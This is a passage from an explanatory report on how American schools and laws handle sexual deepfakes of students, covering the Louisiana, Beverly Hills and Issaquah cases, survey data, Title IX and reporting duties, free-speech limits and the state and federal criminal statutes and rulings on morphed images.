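Less is known about how the school treated the boys. The principal refused to discuss it at the girl's hearing, and the district cited federal student privacy law. According to CBS News' *Louisiana dad speaks out after students allegedly shared "extremely explicit" deepfake*, the family's lawyer said that the boy first charged had moved to another school without being suspended or expelled. The superintendent called the public version of the case "one-sided". Privacy law makes it hard for a district to rebut such a claim, so its silence is weak evidence of whether the claim is true. The district had enough information to expel the girl within three weeks because her offence was on video, while detectives were still searching the accounts that held the evidence against the boys.

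At the alternative school the girl began skipping meals. For several days she completed none of her online work, and according to her father nobody noticed at first. He found her a therapist for depression and anxiety. The school board heard her appeal on 5 November, seven weeks after the expulsion. The superintendent told the board, "Sometimes in life we can be both victims and perpetrators." By the time of the hearing she could have returned to her old school on probation, but the district wanted her to stay away for another 12 weeks because of the missed work.

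The board let her return immediately but put her on probation until 29 January 2026 and barred her from sports, dances and other activities. It left the expulsion on her record, according to KPEL 96.5, a Louisiana radio station.

At the time, the district had only begun to write policies on AI. Its guidance to schools dealt mainly with academic work, and its cyberbullying curriculum dated from 2018. The Louisiana legislature has since passed *Act 496 (SB 346)* (2026), which bans students and staff from using a deepfake to harass, coerce or intimidate a school student. The act took effect on 1 August 2026 and lets the state education board write rules to implement the ban. The family said in November 2025 that it planned to sue the district in federal court, but no lawsuit or ruling appears to have become public by early December 2026.

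### Beverly Hills, Issaquah and a lawsuit in Utah

The school district in Beverly Hills, California, acted much faster. In March 2024, NBC News reported that it had expelled five middle-school students over deepfake nudes of 16 eighth-graders. The expulsions came about two weeks after the district learned of the images. The district could move quickly because it had established who was involved, which required a search warrant at Sixth Ward.

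In 2023, a high school student in Issaquah, near Seattle, made fake nudes of girls at the school, and the police and the school district disagreed about whether the law required the school to report them. According to an April 2024 New York Times report, a detective asked a school official why the school had not told the police. The official asked what she was supposed to report, and the detective answered that schools must by law report sexual abuse, including possible child sexual abuse material. The school then notified the state's child protection service. The district later said its lawyers did not think it had to report fake images to the police.

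Schools still face accusations that they protect the boys. In October 2026 two young women sued the Davis School District in Utah, alleging that boys at their high school had shared nude and fake photos of them and that the school did little to stop it. One allegation, which no court has tested, is that the principal told a girl and her parents not to "ruin these boys' lives", according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *In a Utah high school, boys shared nude and fake photos* (2026).

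Cases like these reach the news because something went wrong or the punishment was unusual, so they are weak evidence of what an ordinary school does.

### What teachers and students report

The best systematic evidence comes from *In Deep Trouble* (Laird, Dwyer and Woelfel, 2024), a report by the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American non-profit that campaigns for civil liberties online. In the summer of 2024, the Center surveyed 1,316 high school students, 1,006 teachers of grades 6 to 12 and 1,028 parents about the school year that had just ended. It ran the surveys online and used quotas and weights to match the samples to the national population.

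The Center for Democracy and Technology repeated its survey a year later for *Hand in Hand*, with 1,030 students, 806 teachers and 1,018 parents, and reused some of the questions.

| | 2023–24 school year | 2024–25 school year |
|---|---|---|
| Students who had heard of a sexual deepfake connected with their school | 15% | 12% |
| Teachers who had heard of one | 11% | 8% |
| Parents who had heard of one | 7% | 10% |
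| Teachers whose school had given them its policy on sexual deepfakes | 28% | 21% |
| Teachers whose training covered whom to tell about one | 13% | 10% |
| Students whose school had told them whom to tell | 15% | 11% |
| Students who had received any guidance | 46% | 40% |
| Teachers aware of a case who reported severe consequences for those who shared the image | 71% (of 103 teachers) | 59% (of 37 teachers) |

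The share of students who had heard of an incident fell slightly, but this is weak evidence of a decline because chance alone could produce a gap of nearly three points between samples of this size. The share of teachers who had received a policy fell by too much for chance to explain.

The most quoted figure is the 71 per cent of teachers who reported a "severe" response, meaning that the school or district reported the student to the police, expelled them or suspended them for at least three days. The question went only to the 103 teachers who had heard of a sexual deepfake at their school, so the figure represents about 73 people, and the margin of error is about nine points either way. Teachers are also more likely to hear about cases that ended in punishment than about cases that nobody investigated.

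Of the same 103 teachers, 43 per cent said that the deepfake showed a teacher or another member of staff, and schools may treat those cases more harshly than those showing students.

Students who knew of a case described milder responses than teachers did. In the slides from the 2024 survey, Center for Democracy and Technology's *Survey Research on Student, Teacher, and Parent Experiences* (2024), 46 per cent of 202 students reported severe consequences. Part of the gap arises because students know less about what schools do. Among teachers, 38 per cent said the school had reported someone to the police, compared with 14 per cent of students, who would often have no way of finding out. Another 15 per cent of the students did not know what had happened, and 11 per cent said the school never caught the person responsible.

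Teachers and students agree that schools usually punish the students they catch. Only 3 per cent of the teachers and 8 per cent of the students said that the school had imposed no punishment. Schools also seem to treat fakes much like real images. Among teachers who knew of a case involving real images, 68 per cent reported severe consequences.

The 2025 figure of 59 per cent comes from 37 teachers and could be off by about 16 points, so it fits either a real softening or no change. Neither survey asked whether schools had punished students shown in the images, so the results would not include a case like the one at Sixth Ward.

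### Help for the students in the images

Schools offered far less to victims. In the 2024 survey, 12 per cent of teachers said their school had provided resources to help victims report an incident to the school, 8 per cent to help them report it to the police, and 5 per cent to help them get images removed from online platforms. Among students, 10 per cent said their school had offered counselling to people shown in a sexual deepfake. Some of the other students probably attended schools that would have offered counselling if a case had come up, but a student deciding whether to report an image would not know that.

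The second survey found that schools were giving victims more help. The share of teachers reporting each of the three kinds of help had risen to between 15 and 17 per cent, and 27 per cent said their school had provided at least one. Yet fewer teachers reported receiving a policy. Schools may be handing out lists of outside organisations, which is easier than agreeing on rules for their staff.

Laird and colleagues argue that schools write policies only after an incident. Among teachers who had heard of a sexual deepfake at their school, 54 per cent had received a policy, compared with 25 per cent of other teachers. Their explanation is the most natural one, but the survey took place at a single point in time and cannot show whether the incident or the policy came first. Training also makes teachers more likely to notice an incident, which would produce some of the same gap.

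Parents in the survey wanted gentler responses than schools were giving. Only 17 per cent supported reporting a student to the police for a first offence, and 27 per cent for a repeat offence. They preferred teaching the student about the harm. But the comparison is not quite fair to schools, because the survey added that option after the teachers had answered, so no teacher could say that their school had done it. Parents could also choose at most three responses, which held down the support for each one, while teachers could tick everything that applied.

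Of the students surveyed, 30 per cent agreed that jail was too harsh for sharing a sexual deepfake and 42 per cent disagreed, but 45 per cent thought first-time offenders should face lighter criminal consequences.

Most of this evidence is more than a year old, and these tools change quickly. Newer data from Education Week's research centre also indicate that many educators do not know the risks well, according to Banerji (2026), in *Fake AI Images Are Targeting Students and Teachers. Schools Aren't Prepared*. Districts that want a policy can start from a model one that the Center for Democracy and Technology published in 2025, EdCal's *Survey* (2025) reported.

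### What interviews add

Pfefferkorn's study at Stanford combined 52 interviews with documents from four public school districts. This evidence can show from the inside how a school's response goes wrong, which a tick-box survey cannot. But the interviews cannot show how common a practice is, and four districts out of roughly 13,000 are too few to be representative.

The study found that most schools were not discussing nudify tools with their students, and that some of those that had dealt with an incident had made mistakes. Interviewees disagreed about what should happen to the student who made the deepfake, understandably, since the same act can be both a serious sexual offence against the girl in the picture and the impulsive behaviour of a 13-year-old who found an app. A school that has not decided this in advance has to decide it in the days after a report, when families on both sides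 are angry.

### Prevention lessons

Few schools teach students about sexual deepfakes in any detail. In the 2025 survey, 11 per cent of students said their school had explained what a sexual deepfake is, 12 per cent said it had explained the harm to the person shown, and 15 per cent said it had explained the punishment for sharing one. Experts quoted by Education Week complain that more effort has gone into punishment than prevention. Woelfel, of the Center for Democracy and Technology, wants schools to go beyond threats and tell students "who you report something like this to".

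In the same survey, 80 per cent of students thought criminal penalties would be effective in stopping students from sharing these images, and 77 per cent thought expulsion would be. Telling the student's parents, which takes far less effort and does no lasting damage, was rated effective by 75 per cent, and schoolwide discussions of the harm to victims by 65 per cent. These are guesses, mostly by people who would never make such an image. Research on crime has generally found that the chance of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment, and in 2024 only 34 per cent of students thought their school was good at catching those who share sexual deepfakes.

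Some adults worry that a lesson about nudify tools will advertise them, though nobody appears to have tested this directly. Most young people who admit to making deepfakes found the technology through social media, so students can learn about it even if schools say nothing. But a lesson could still introduce the tools to students who had not heard of them.

*Effects of the National Youth Anti-Drug Media Campaign on Youths* (Hornik, Jacobsohn and colleagues, 2008) evaluated years of American government advertising against drugs and found no reduction in marijuana use and some signs of an increase. One explanation it offered was that the advertisements had given teenagers the impression that their peers were using marijuana. A lesson that presents sexual deepfakes as something everyone is doing could backfire in the same way, and it would also be false, since only a small minority of students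 make them. Teachers can explain the harm, the law and where to get help without naming a tool or describing how it works.

Trials of programmes to reduce cyberbullying, a related problem, give modest grounds for hope. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Interventions to Decrease Cyberbullying Perpetration and Victimization* (Polanin, Espelage and colleagues, 2022) combined 50 studies with about 45,000 participants. The programmes reduced cyberbullying by 0.18 standard deviations on average. This means the average student in a programme did less cyberbullying than about 57 per cent of students outside it, compared with 50 per cent if the programmes had no effect.

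Lessons that only give information look weaker. Mishna, Cook and colleagues (2011) found only three studies good enough for their review, *Interventions to Prevent and Reduce Cyber Abuse of Youth*. Students in the programmes learned more about online safety, but their risky behaviour did not clearly change. Few controlled trials have tested lessons about sexting, the closest older parallel to deepfakes.

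The most relevant trial may be one on in-person sexual harassment. In *Shifting Boundaries* (2013), Taylor, Stein and colleagues randomly assigned 117 classes in 30 New York City middle schools to classroom lessons, building-wide measures, both or neither. The building-wide measures included posters, more staff in places where students felt unsafe, and orders that kept a student away from someone they had harassed. Six months later, students in schools with these measures reported less sexual violence by other students, with or without the lessons. Lessons alone did not have that effect. A stay-away order would have put the boy and the girl at Sixth Ward on different buses.

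A trial that directly counts the students who make sexual deepfakes would be very hard to run. If 1 student in 1,000 makes one of a classmate and a lesson halves that rate, researchers would need about 47,000 students in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, and more if the makers cluster in certain schools. Researchers could much more easily measure whether other students pass on an image they receive and whether they know which adult to tell.

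## What does American law require schools to do, and what does it allow?

Suppose a 14-year-old boy uses his own phone at home on a Sunday evening to make a sexual deepfake of a girl in his class. On Monday he shows it to three friends on the school bus but doesn't send it to anyone. One of the friends tells a teacher.

Most of the rules that apply here were made long before nudify tools existed. Child-abuse law may require the teacher to report the image. Title IX may require the school to support the girl and investigate, and state bullying law usually requires the school to have a policy it can apply. The Constitution and federal privacy law limit how the school may punish the boy and whom it may tell. The school has wide power to act because he showed the image on the bus, but its duties are much less clear.

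### Does the teacher have to report it?

In most states, school staff are mandated reporters, who must by law report suspected child sexual abuse to the police or a child-welfare agency. Pfefferkorn explains that sexual abuse includes using a child to produce CSAM, but that nudifying a photograph does not involve the child's participation. The federal definition, for example, covers using, persuading or coercing a child to engage in or simulate sexually explicit conduct so that someone can produce an image. The girl in the example did neither, since she was clothed in the photograph and knew nothing about the fake.

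On a literal reading, the teacher may not have to report anything. The opposing argument is that many states now treat such images as CSAM, and it would be odd if making one were a serious crime against the girl but not abuse of her. The detective and the school district in Issaquah disagreed on much the same point.

Reporting laws may also not apply because of the boy's age. In some states, the legal definition of child abuse mainly covers harm by parents and other adults responsible for a child, and Pennsylvania's excluded most harm by other children. Even if such a state rewrote the words about "using a child," its teachers might still have no duty to report a 14-year-old.

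Few states, if any, seem to have settled the matter. In July 2025 Pfefferkorn urged states to explicitly mention deepfake nudes in their reporting laws, but named none that already did. The Pennsylvania bill, which passed the state Senate, would address the second gap, abuse by other children. Elsewhere, districts have to rely on their lawyers. Some schools that did not report have faced police inquiries and lawsuits.

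Uncertainty about whether the duty to report covers fake nudes should matter less in practice than it does, because a teacher who hears about a nude picture of a student usually can't tell whether it is fake. If it is real, someone may have coerced the student into posing, and the duty to report is much clearer. The duty requires only reasonable suspicion. States protect people who report in good faith, and nearly all make failing to report a crime, so a cautious teacher would report.

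A report may subject the boy to a police investigation at 14, and Pfefferkorn is deeply sceptical of criminal punishment for children who do this. But a report does not oblige a prosecutor to bring charges, and it may help officers get hold of his phone while the image is still on it.

### Which Title IX rule is in force?

The U.S. Department of Education's regulations set schools' specific duties under Title IX. In 2024 the Biden administration replaced the department's 2020 rule with a broader one, and in its commentary on the new rule the department mentioned intimate images altered or generated by AI as a possible form of harassment. The 2020 rule is now back in force.

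Courts stopped the 2024 Title IX rule for reasons unrelated to deepfakes. Eight courts blocked it in 2024 and two struck it down in early 2025, partly because it extended protection to gender identity (Modan, 2026, *Education Department takes 2024 Title IX rule off the books*). The U.S. Department of Education then told schools that it would enforce the 2020 rule again. The department formally repealed the 2024 rule in September 2026, but this changed little for schools because the 2020 rule had effectively applied since early 2025 (Walsh, 2026, *Ed. Dept. Officially Kills Biden Rule That Added LGBTQ+ Protections*).

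Under the 2020 rule, a student's unwelcome conduct counts as sexual harassment if it is so "severe, pervasive, and objectively offensive" that it effectively denies someone equal access to education. Sexual assault and stalking count without meeting that test. The 2024 rule had required conduct to be severe or pervasive, but not necessarily both.

Showing the image to three friends on a phone for a minute may not count as pervasive harassment. *When the Image Isn’t Real*, a guide from TNG Consulting, a firm that advises schools on Title IX, recommends considering whether the student showed, sent or posted the image, whether others could forward it, and how it affected the girl, as well as the number of viewers. Showing it is the mildest of the three, because the boy keeps the only copy. If the rumour spreads and the girl starts skipping classes to avoid him, the case for harassment becomes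 much stronger, because she can lose equal access to her education without leaving the school.

The school's duty to respond is also limited to harassment within its "education program or activity", which covers settings where it has substantial control over both the accused student and the situation. That includes a school bus but not the boy's bedroom. If he had sent the image to a group chat on Sunday night, the rule would probably not have covered that message, though it could have covered students who passed the image around at school on Monday. The 2024 rule was broader here too, requiring schools to deal with a hostile environment at school even if some of the conduct behind it had happened elsewhere.

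### What the girl and the boy are entitled to

A school is on notice once any employee knows of the alleged harassment, so telling one teacher is enough. The Title IX coordinator must then contact the girl and offer her free supportive measures, whether or not she files a formal complaint. These can include counselling, more time for assignments, a changed timetable, or an order that keeps the two students apart. The measures must not punish the boy or burden him unreasonably. Seating him at the front of the bus, or moving him to another bus, would probably be acceptable.

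An investigation under the rule begins only when the girl, her parent or the coordinator signs a formal complaint. The school must then give the boy written notice of the allegations and presume he is not responsible until it reaches a decision. Both families get at least ten days to respond to the evidence and at least ten more to respond to the investigator's report. Someone other than the investigator decides the case, and either side can appeal. Elementary and secondary schools do not have to hold a live hearing.

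Until this process ends, the school cannot punish the boy for the harassment. It can remove him earlier only if he is an immediate threat to someone's physical health or safety, and a fake image will rarely meet that standard by itself. The two waiting periods alone add up to 20 days, so an expulsion within about two weeks, as in Beverly Hills, would be almost impossible unless both families agreed to an informal resolution.

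These rules perversely delay punishment for the more serious incidents. If the coordinator decides that an incident falls short of the federal definition, the school must dismiss the Title IX complaint, but it can still punish the boy under its ordinary code of conduct, perhaps the next day. If the incident is serious enough to count as sexual harassment, the punishment has to wait for weeks. The delay protects a student whom classmates have wrongly accused, a real risk when nobody in authority has seen the image, but it is much harder to defend when the boy admits what he did. During the delay, the girl depends on the supportive measures.

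### How strongly does Washington enforce it?

The U.S. Department of Education's Office for Civil Rights investigates complaints against schools, and a school that refuses to comply can lose its federal money. Families can also sue for damages, under a separate test developed by the courts.

The U.S. Department of Education is actively pursuing Title IX cases, but not cases like this one. On 10 July 2026 it announced investigations into 20 school districts, chosen because their own data suggested they might have mishandled sexual misconduct. The department describes the initiative as protecting students from adults who work in schools. The law firm Parker Poe (2026) told its clients that the announcement created no new legal requirements. Ms. Magazine (2026) doubted that letters, press releases and "selectively targeted investigations" would do much to protect students.

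One part of the guidance is still useful for deepfake cases. It presses schools to conduct their own investigations instead of simply handing the matter to the police, according to Straight Arrow's *Education Dept. launches crackdown on school sexual misconduct, but critics question impact*.

The U.S. Department of Education's (2026) list of Title IX actions for June 2026 also includes new investigations in three states and letters threatening enforcement against three Kansas districts. The department can move quickly when it chooses. But in March 2025 it closed seven of the civil rights office's 12 regional branches, and a family complaining about a single image on a bus has little reason to expect a fast answer. For most schools, a lawsuit is probably the more immediate worry.

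### State bullying laws

Almost every state requires its schools to have a bullying policy, so the simplest way to cover deepfakes is to add them to bullying law. Illinois did this in July 2025 with a law that classes generating and distributing AI deepfakes as cyberbullying and gives schools until 1 July 2026 to update their policies. Schools are also expected to pursue discipline and to teach students about misuse of AI, according to *How One State's Schools Are Updating Policies to Fight AI Deepfakes* (Banerji, 2026).

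The older parts of the Illinois statute fit the example better than Title IX does. Their ban on bullying expressly covers school buses. Conduct need only be severe or pervasive, and the ban applies if a school could reasonably predict serious harm to the student's mental health or schoolwork. The school has authority over messages sent from home if they substantially disrupt its work. The statute also calls on schools to try to notify the parents of the students involved within 24 hours of learning of the incident. At Sixth Ward, where staff allegedly refused to let a girl call her father, such a rule would have given the family a specific provision to cite.

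Legislation in other states is worded differently. Under Louisiana's 2026 act, a boy who showed an image to his friends for a laugh could argue that he did not use it to harass, coerce or intimidate anyone. A failed Texas bill would have added deepfake nudes to the state's definition of cyberbullying. The bill also covered production, so policies written under it would have applied to the boy in the example even if he had never shown the image on the bus.

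The Illinois law has changed school policies less than one might expect. Daniel Krause, the principal of Willowbrook High School, added terms such as "deepfakes" and "likeness" to his school's policy, but he and other principals had started this work before the law passed. He prefers broad wording because deepfakes often accompany other kinds of cyberbullying. Arwen Lyp, the principal of Downers Grove South, left her school's policy unchanged because she thinks "cyberbullying" already covers deepfakes. Both positions are defensible, but Krause's leaves parents less room to argue that the rule did not apply.

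Jeff Wardle, the principal of Buffalo Grove, concentrated on teaching. He planned an open training session for students on what deepfakes are and what can happen to people who make them. He also wanted the school's police officer to raise the subject in talks that already covered drinking and smoking. These three principals were willing to discuss their plans with a reporter, so their answers can't show how many Illinois schools met the deadline.

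### Free speech

Public school students have a constitutional right to free speech, and the Supreme Court has limited when schools may punish them for it. These limits do not apply to private schools, which are bound mainly by their contracts with families.

In *Tinker v. Des Moines* (1969), the Supreme Court sided with students whose schools had suspended them for wearing black armbands to protest the Vietnam War. It held that a school may restrict student expression that would materially and substantially disrupt its work or invade the rights of others, and found that the armbands did neither. In *Bethel v. Fraser* (1986), the Court allowed schools to punish lewd speech on their premises without proof of disruption.

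The school therefore has strong legal grounds to discipline the boy for what he did on the bus. He showed classmates a sexual image while in the school's care, the image had no message comparable to that of the armbands, and it invaded the rights of the girl it depicted.

It is harder to say whether a school can punish a student for making a deepfake at home. *Mahanoy Area School District v. B.L.* (2021) concerned a Pennsylvania student who failed to make the varsity cheerleading squad and posted a vulgar Snapchat message about the school and cheerleading while off campus on a weekend. The school suspended her from the junior varsity squad for a year, and the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 that this violated her First Amendment rights. The Court reasoned that parents are normally responsible for what children say outside school, and that if schools could punish speech both on and off campus, a student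 might have no chance to say certain things at all.

But the Court said that schools may still need to regulate some off-campus speech, such as "serious or severe bullying or harassment targeting particular individuals." The cheerleader had not targeted anyone by name, while a sexual deepfake depicts a particular girl.

Lower courts have also upheld discipline in cases closer to the example. In *Kowalski v. Berkeley County Schools* (2011), a federal appeals court upheld a West Virginia school's suspension of a student who had created a web page on her home computer ridiculing a classmate in sexual terms. *Doe v. Hopkinton Public Schools* (2021), decided after *Mahanoy*, upheld the suspension of students who had encouraged the bullying of a teammate in a Snapchat group. Students who encourage a deepfake's maker in a group chat may therefore face discipline too.

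The school's legal case for punishing the boy would be weakest if he had made the image at home and shown it to nobody. Nothing would have happened at school, and the girl might not know the image existed. Police could still investigate, and some states, including Florida, let schools suspend a student whom prosecutors have charged with a felony committed off campus. Without such a law, a school that expelled him would be testing how far the harassment exception in *Mahanoy* extends.

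### Suspension, expulsion and evidence

Public schools must also give students due process, meaning a fair procedure, before removing them from school. *Goss v. Lopez* (1975) set the minimum for suspensions of up to ten days. The school has to tell the student what the accusation is and, if the student denies it, explain the evidence and listen to the student's side. A principal can do this in a few minutes. If a student presents a continuing danger, the school can send the student home first and hold the hearing soon afterwards.

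For longer suspensions and expulsions, the Court said that more formal procedures may be necessary, and state laws usually require a hearing. In the bus example, the principal could suspend the boy on Tuesday on the word of the three friends, unless the school is treating the matter as Title IX harassment. To expel him, the school would need evidence that could withstand a challenge from his parents. If he has a disability that entitles him to special education, federal law also requires the school to decide, before removing him for more than ten school days, whether the disability caused the conduct.

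Gathering evidence from private phones can take weeks, as it did at Sixth Ward, but the school can offer the girl supportive measures in the meantime because they do not require proof.

### What the school may tell the girl's parents

Schools often cite the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA), a 1974 law that bars schools with federal funding from disclosing a student's education records without consent from a parent, or from the student once they turn 18. These records include an accused student's disciplinary file, so the victim's parents may never learn whether the school suspended the student and will find it hard to judge whether it took the matter seriously. Pfefferkorn considers student privacy laws essential for protecting victims, witnesses and accused students, but notes that they also keep researchers from learning the outcomes of particular cases.

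The law restricts disclosure less than some schools imply. A principal may tell parents that their daughter appears in an image. The school may also tell her about a measure that directly concerns her, such as an order that the boy stay away from her.

The biggest exception is Title IX. At the end of a formal complaint, the 2020 rule requires the school to send both sides a written decision that includes any punishment for the accused. A family that wants to know the outcome therefore has a good reason to file a formal complaint, even though the process is slower, and schools should explain this to parents before the parents decide.

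### Model policies and where they conflict

Several organisations have written advice for schools on fitting these rules together. The best known is the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Model Non-Consensual Intimate Imagery (NCII) Policy and Infographic for K-12 Schools* (2025), drafted with a task force of outside advocates and other interested groups. The policy defines the offence of sharing real or fake intimate images, sets out the school's role, and explains how students can report an image and what support they can get. Schools can add the text to their existing rules on Title IX, bullying or digital citizenship. The policy covers the sharing in the bus example, but a district that also wants to cover making the images, as Illinois does, may have to add to it.

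Kristin Woelfel, a lawyer at the centre, wants policies to warn students that they could face a felony charge and to list services that help get images taken down. She told Banerji that an adult's first reaction to a report can affect how well the student recovers. Girls and LGBTQ+ students were the most likely victims in the centre's survey and had less confidence in school officials, according to EdCal.

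Wilmoth (2025), writing for the anti-sexual-violence organisation RAINN, suggests extending rules against retaliation to students who share deepfakes of a victim. Opportunity Labs, a non-profit, has published on the End Deepfakes site a policy framework and a guide to handling incidents. Government Technology reports that the non-profit aims to add support for students to a response that police have so far dominated. One policy can include both this approach and Woelfel's felony warning, though a frightened 13-year-old may remember only the warning.

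The most serious conflict is about evidence. TNG Consulting advises administrators not to view, request or keep the images, because an image of a minor may be CSAM even if it is fake, and to rely instead on written descriptions and work with the police. Krause likewise trains his teachers to pass on a report without looking at the picture. But in August, Institutional Compliance Solutions (2026), another Title IX consultancy, prepared training slides for school staff that list failure to preserve evidence as a common mistake. The slides suggest asking whether anyone has saved screenshots, and don't distinguish images of adults from images of minors at that point.

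Both firms have a reason for their advice. Snapchat messages disappear, and at Sixth Ward staff doubted girls who were telling the truth because there was no picture. But a screenshot of the image is a new copy of it, and an administrator who collects several could end up with a folder of apparent CSAM. Federal law offers a defence to people who have fewer than three such images and promptly destroy them or report them to the police, but that gives a school investigation little protection. It is safer for staff to write down the account names, the times, the app and who saw the image, and to leave the image for the police. A screenshot of the surrounding conversation that does not show the picture is much less risky.

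The Future of Privacy Forum (2025), a think tank that works on data protection, advises schools to agree with local police in advance on which incidents need a police response and who does what. Such an agreement might have prevented the confusion over who should act on the Lancaster tip, but it cannot override a state's reporting law. If the law requires a teacher to report an image, the teacher must do so even if the school and the police have agreed to treat showing it once on a bus as minor.

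## Which American criminal laws cover these images, and where are the gaps?

Nearly every state now has a criminal law that covers sexual deepfakes, but in 2023 many did not, because legislators had written their statutes for photographs of real bodies. Some laws required proof that a real child had taken part, or that the body was the victim's own. Others could cover a fake only if someone shared it, or shared it to harass the victim. Federal law has banned altered sexual images of real children since 1996, but it does not cover every fake nude, and federal prosecutors seldom charge children.

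### Did a real child take part?

States wrote their child pornography laws mainly to stop adults from using children as models and performers. In *People v. Gerber* (2011), the California Court of Appeal had to decide whether such a law covered a father who had used Microsoft Paint to put his 13-year-old daughter's head on pornographic pictures of women. The statute banned possessing material that depicts someone under 18 "personally engaging in or simulating sexual conduct." Prosecutors argued that the pictures depicted the girl because she is the person a viewer sees.

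The court gave more weight to "personally". The legislature had first used this wording in 1977, long before photo-editing software, to stop people from exploiting children in front of a camera. The court therefore held that a real child must have engaged in or simulated the conduct, and it reversed the father's conviction for possessing child pornography.

Florida's courts had reached a similar result in *Stelmack v. State* (2010), which concerned a school principal who had put pupils' heads on pictures of nude women. Florida law banned images of "sexual conduct by a child", which it defined to include "actual or simulated" sexual acts but only "actual" lewd exhibition of the genitals. The pictures fell outside that definition because the bodies belonged to adults.

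A year later, in *Parker v. State* (2011), the same court heard the appeal of a Sunday school teacher who had cut children's heads out of photographs, pasted them onto pictures of adult women, and received a five-year prison sentence. Three of the ten pictures showed sexual acts, which the law covered even if simulated, but two of the three judges reversed the convictions on those as well. They relied on a U.S. Supreme Court ruling that simulated sex must involve actual children and look real to a reasonable viewer. The dissenting judge replied that Florida's definition required only the appearance of a sexual act.

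An AI fake would look far more real than the teacher's cut-outs, but under the majority's reasoning the law still wouldn't cover it, because the child shown did nothing sexual.

The Parker judges suggested that the legislature could, "and perhaps should," rewrite the statute, and the legislature did so in 2022. The statute now covers images "created, altered, adapted, or modified" to portray an identifiable minor in sexual conduct (Florida Senate's online copy, 2024). It also covers lewd exhibition that is "actual or simulated", which removes the loophole that had freed the principal.

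California extended its CSAM law to digitally altered and AI-generated images in 2024, effective January 2025. *Gerber* still applied when Beverly Hills expelled five students in March 2024, so a state prosecutor would have struggled to charge the makers of the images with a CSAM offence.

### Whose body, and for what purpose?

Many revenge porn laws cover only images of a person's own body, so they may not cover deepfakes. They otherwise seem a more natural fit, because they deal with humiliation rather than the sexual exploitation of children. In October 2023, when girls at a New Jersey high school learned that classmates had made fake nudes of them, the state had no criminal law that mentioned deepfakes. Its privacy statute punished anyone who disclosed, without consent, an image of another person's exposed intimate parts, but the intimate parts in the fake nudes were not the girls' own.

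A prosecutor could have argued that viewers would see the girl as exposed, or used the state's law on sexual images of children, but it was unclear whether either would work. Jon Bramnick, a state senator whose district included the town, said he was looking into whether any existing law applied and would draft one if none did. In April 2025, New Jersey made it a crime to create or share a deepfake for an unlawful purpose, punishable by up to five years in prison.

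Even a law written for deepfakes could fail to cover the images that students make. In 2023 a student in Aledo, Texas, used software to make several high school classmates look nude in photographs, then posted the images on Snapchat. Texas's new law on sexual deepfakes covered only videos.

Virginia added fake images to its revenge porn law in 2019, before any other state. But prosecutors there must prove that the person shared the image maliciously, with intent to "coerce, harass, or intimidate." A student who makes an image and keeps it commits no crime under this law. A student who shares one can say he thought it was funny and had nothing against the girl, and many students do give humour as their reason. A jury may not believe him, but the prosecutor must prove his intent beyond a reasonable doubt.

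### What the Supreme Court left open

Some gaps come from the First Amendment, so legislatures cannot close them by rewriting a statute. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Supreme Court held that the government may not punish someone merely for possessing obscene material at home. Obscenity is a narrow legal category, limited to material that appeals to a prurient interest in sex, is patently offensive by community standards, and lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

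The Court has treated CSAM differently. *New York v. Ferber* (1982) let states ban its distribution whether or not it is obscene, because making it requires abusing a child and circulating it prolongs the harm. *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990) let states ban possessing it at home as well.

Congress went further in 1996 and banned images that merely appear to show a minor, including computer-generated ones. The Supreme Court struck down that ban in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002). It reasoned that an image made without a real child records no crime and has no victim, so the arguments in *Ferber* did not apply.

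The 1996 law also banned morphed images of identifiable minors, a provision nobody in the case had challenged. The Court remarked that such images "implicate the interests of real children" and are in that sense closer to those in *Ferber*, but it did not decide whether the Constitution protects them. It still has not decided, so the legal status of a sexual deepfake of a classmate depends on how lower courts have read that remark.

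In *State v. Zidel* (2008), the New Hampshire Supreme Court reversed the nine possession convictions of Marshall Zidel, a photographer at a children's summer camp. He had put the heads of girls at the camp on the bodies of women engaged in sexual acts, and had given discs containing the pictures to the camp's director. The judges accepted that distributing such pictures might hurt the girls. But they reasoned that possession alone did not, because the girls had taken no part in making the pictures and did not know they existed. Any harm would come from distribution, which the state could punish separately.

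Justice Hicks dissented, arguing that a child can be a victim of sexual exploitation without having engaged in the activity shown (Sun Journal, 2008).

The majority's argument is weaker when the maker is a classmate. Zidel's pictures were discovered because he handed them over, whereas students often make images to show to friends, and the girl usually finds out. Even so, the ruling could protect a New Hampshire student who made a fake using an adult's body and never shared it. The state legislature cannot override the ruling by rewording the statute, because the ruling rests on the federal Constitution.

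### How the federal appeals courts have ruled

Federal appeals courts have mostly ruled the other way. In *United States v. Bach* (2005), the Eighth Circuit, which covers Arkansas and six Midwestern states, upheld a conviction for receiving a picture that combined a child actor's face with another boy's nude body. It reasoned that the actor was a victim each time someone displayed the picture. The picture contained a real child's body, and the court left open whether the same would be true of a picture without one.

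Two federal appeals courts have since treated morphed images as unprotected by the First Amendment because they harm the real children whose faces appear in them. In *United States v. Hotaling* (2011), the Second Circuit upheld a conviction over images that put girls' faces on adult bodies. In *United States v. Mecham* (2020), the Fifth Circuit upheld the conviction of a man who had put his grandchildren's faces on pictures of adults. Mecham was convicted of possession, so that ruling directly conflicts with *Zidel*.

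The Eighth Circuit was more cautious in *United States v. Anderson* (2014). A man had put his young half-sister's face on a picture of adults having sex and sent it to her. The court assumed that the Constitution might protect the image, but upheld his conviction because the government had a compelling reason to protect her and no less restrictive way to do so. This reasoning supports punishing sharing more strongly than punishing possession, since an image that nobody else has seen has done less harm.

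Willamette Law Online's summary of *Shoemaker v. Taylor* (2013) lists the Ninth Circuit among the courts that deny protection to morphed images. The case is weaker authority than the summary suggests, because Shoemaker was asking a federal court to overturn a state conviction. A federal court can do that only if the state courts departed from clearly established Supreme Court law, and the Supreme Court had never ruled on morphed images.

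All of these cases involved adults with pictures of children, and most of the images were crude composites. AI strengthens the case for punishment, because a more convincing picture does more harm to the person in it. It also gives the defence a new argument. The Supreme Court described morphing as altering a photograph, which is what a nudify tool does, but a model trained on many pictures of a girl can generate a new one without altering any of them. The federal definition probably covers both, since it includes images "created" to show an identifiable minor.

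### The Anderegg case

The most important recent decision came in a case about images of children who do not exist. In 2024 federal prosecutors charged Steven Anderegg, a Wisconsin software engineer, with using the image generator Stable Diffusion to make obscene pictures of young children and sending some to a minor on Instagram. The deputy attorney general said "CSAM generated by AI is still CSAM" when the Justice Department announced the case.

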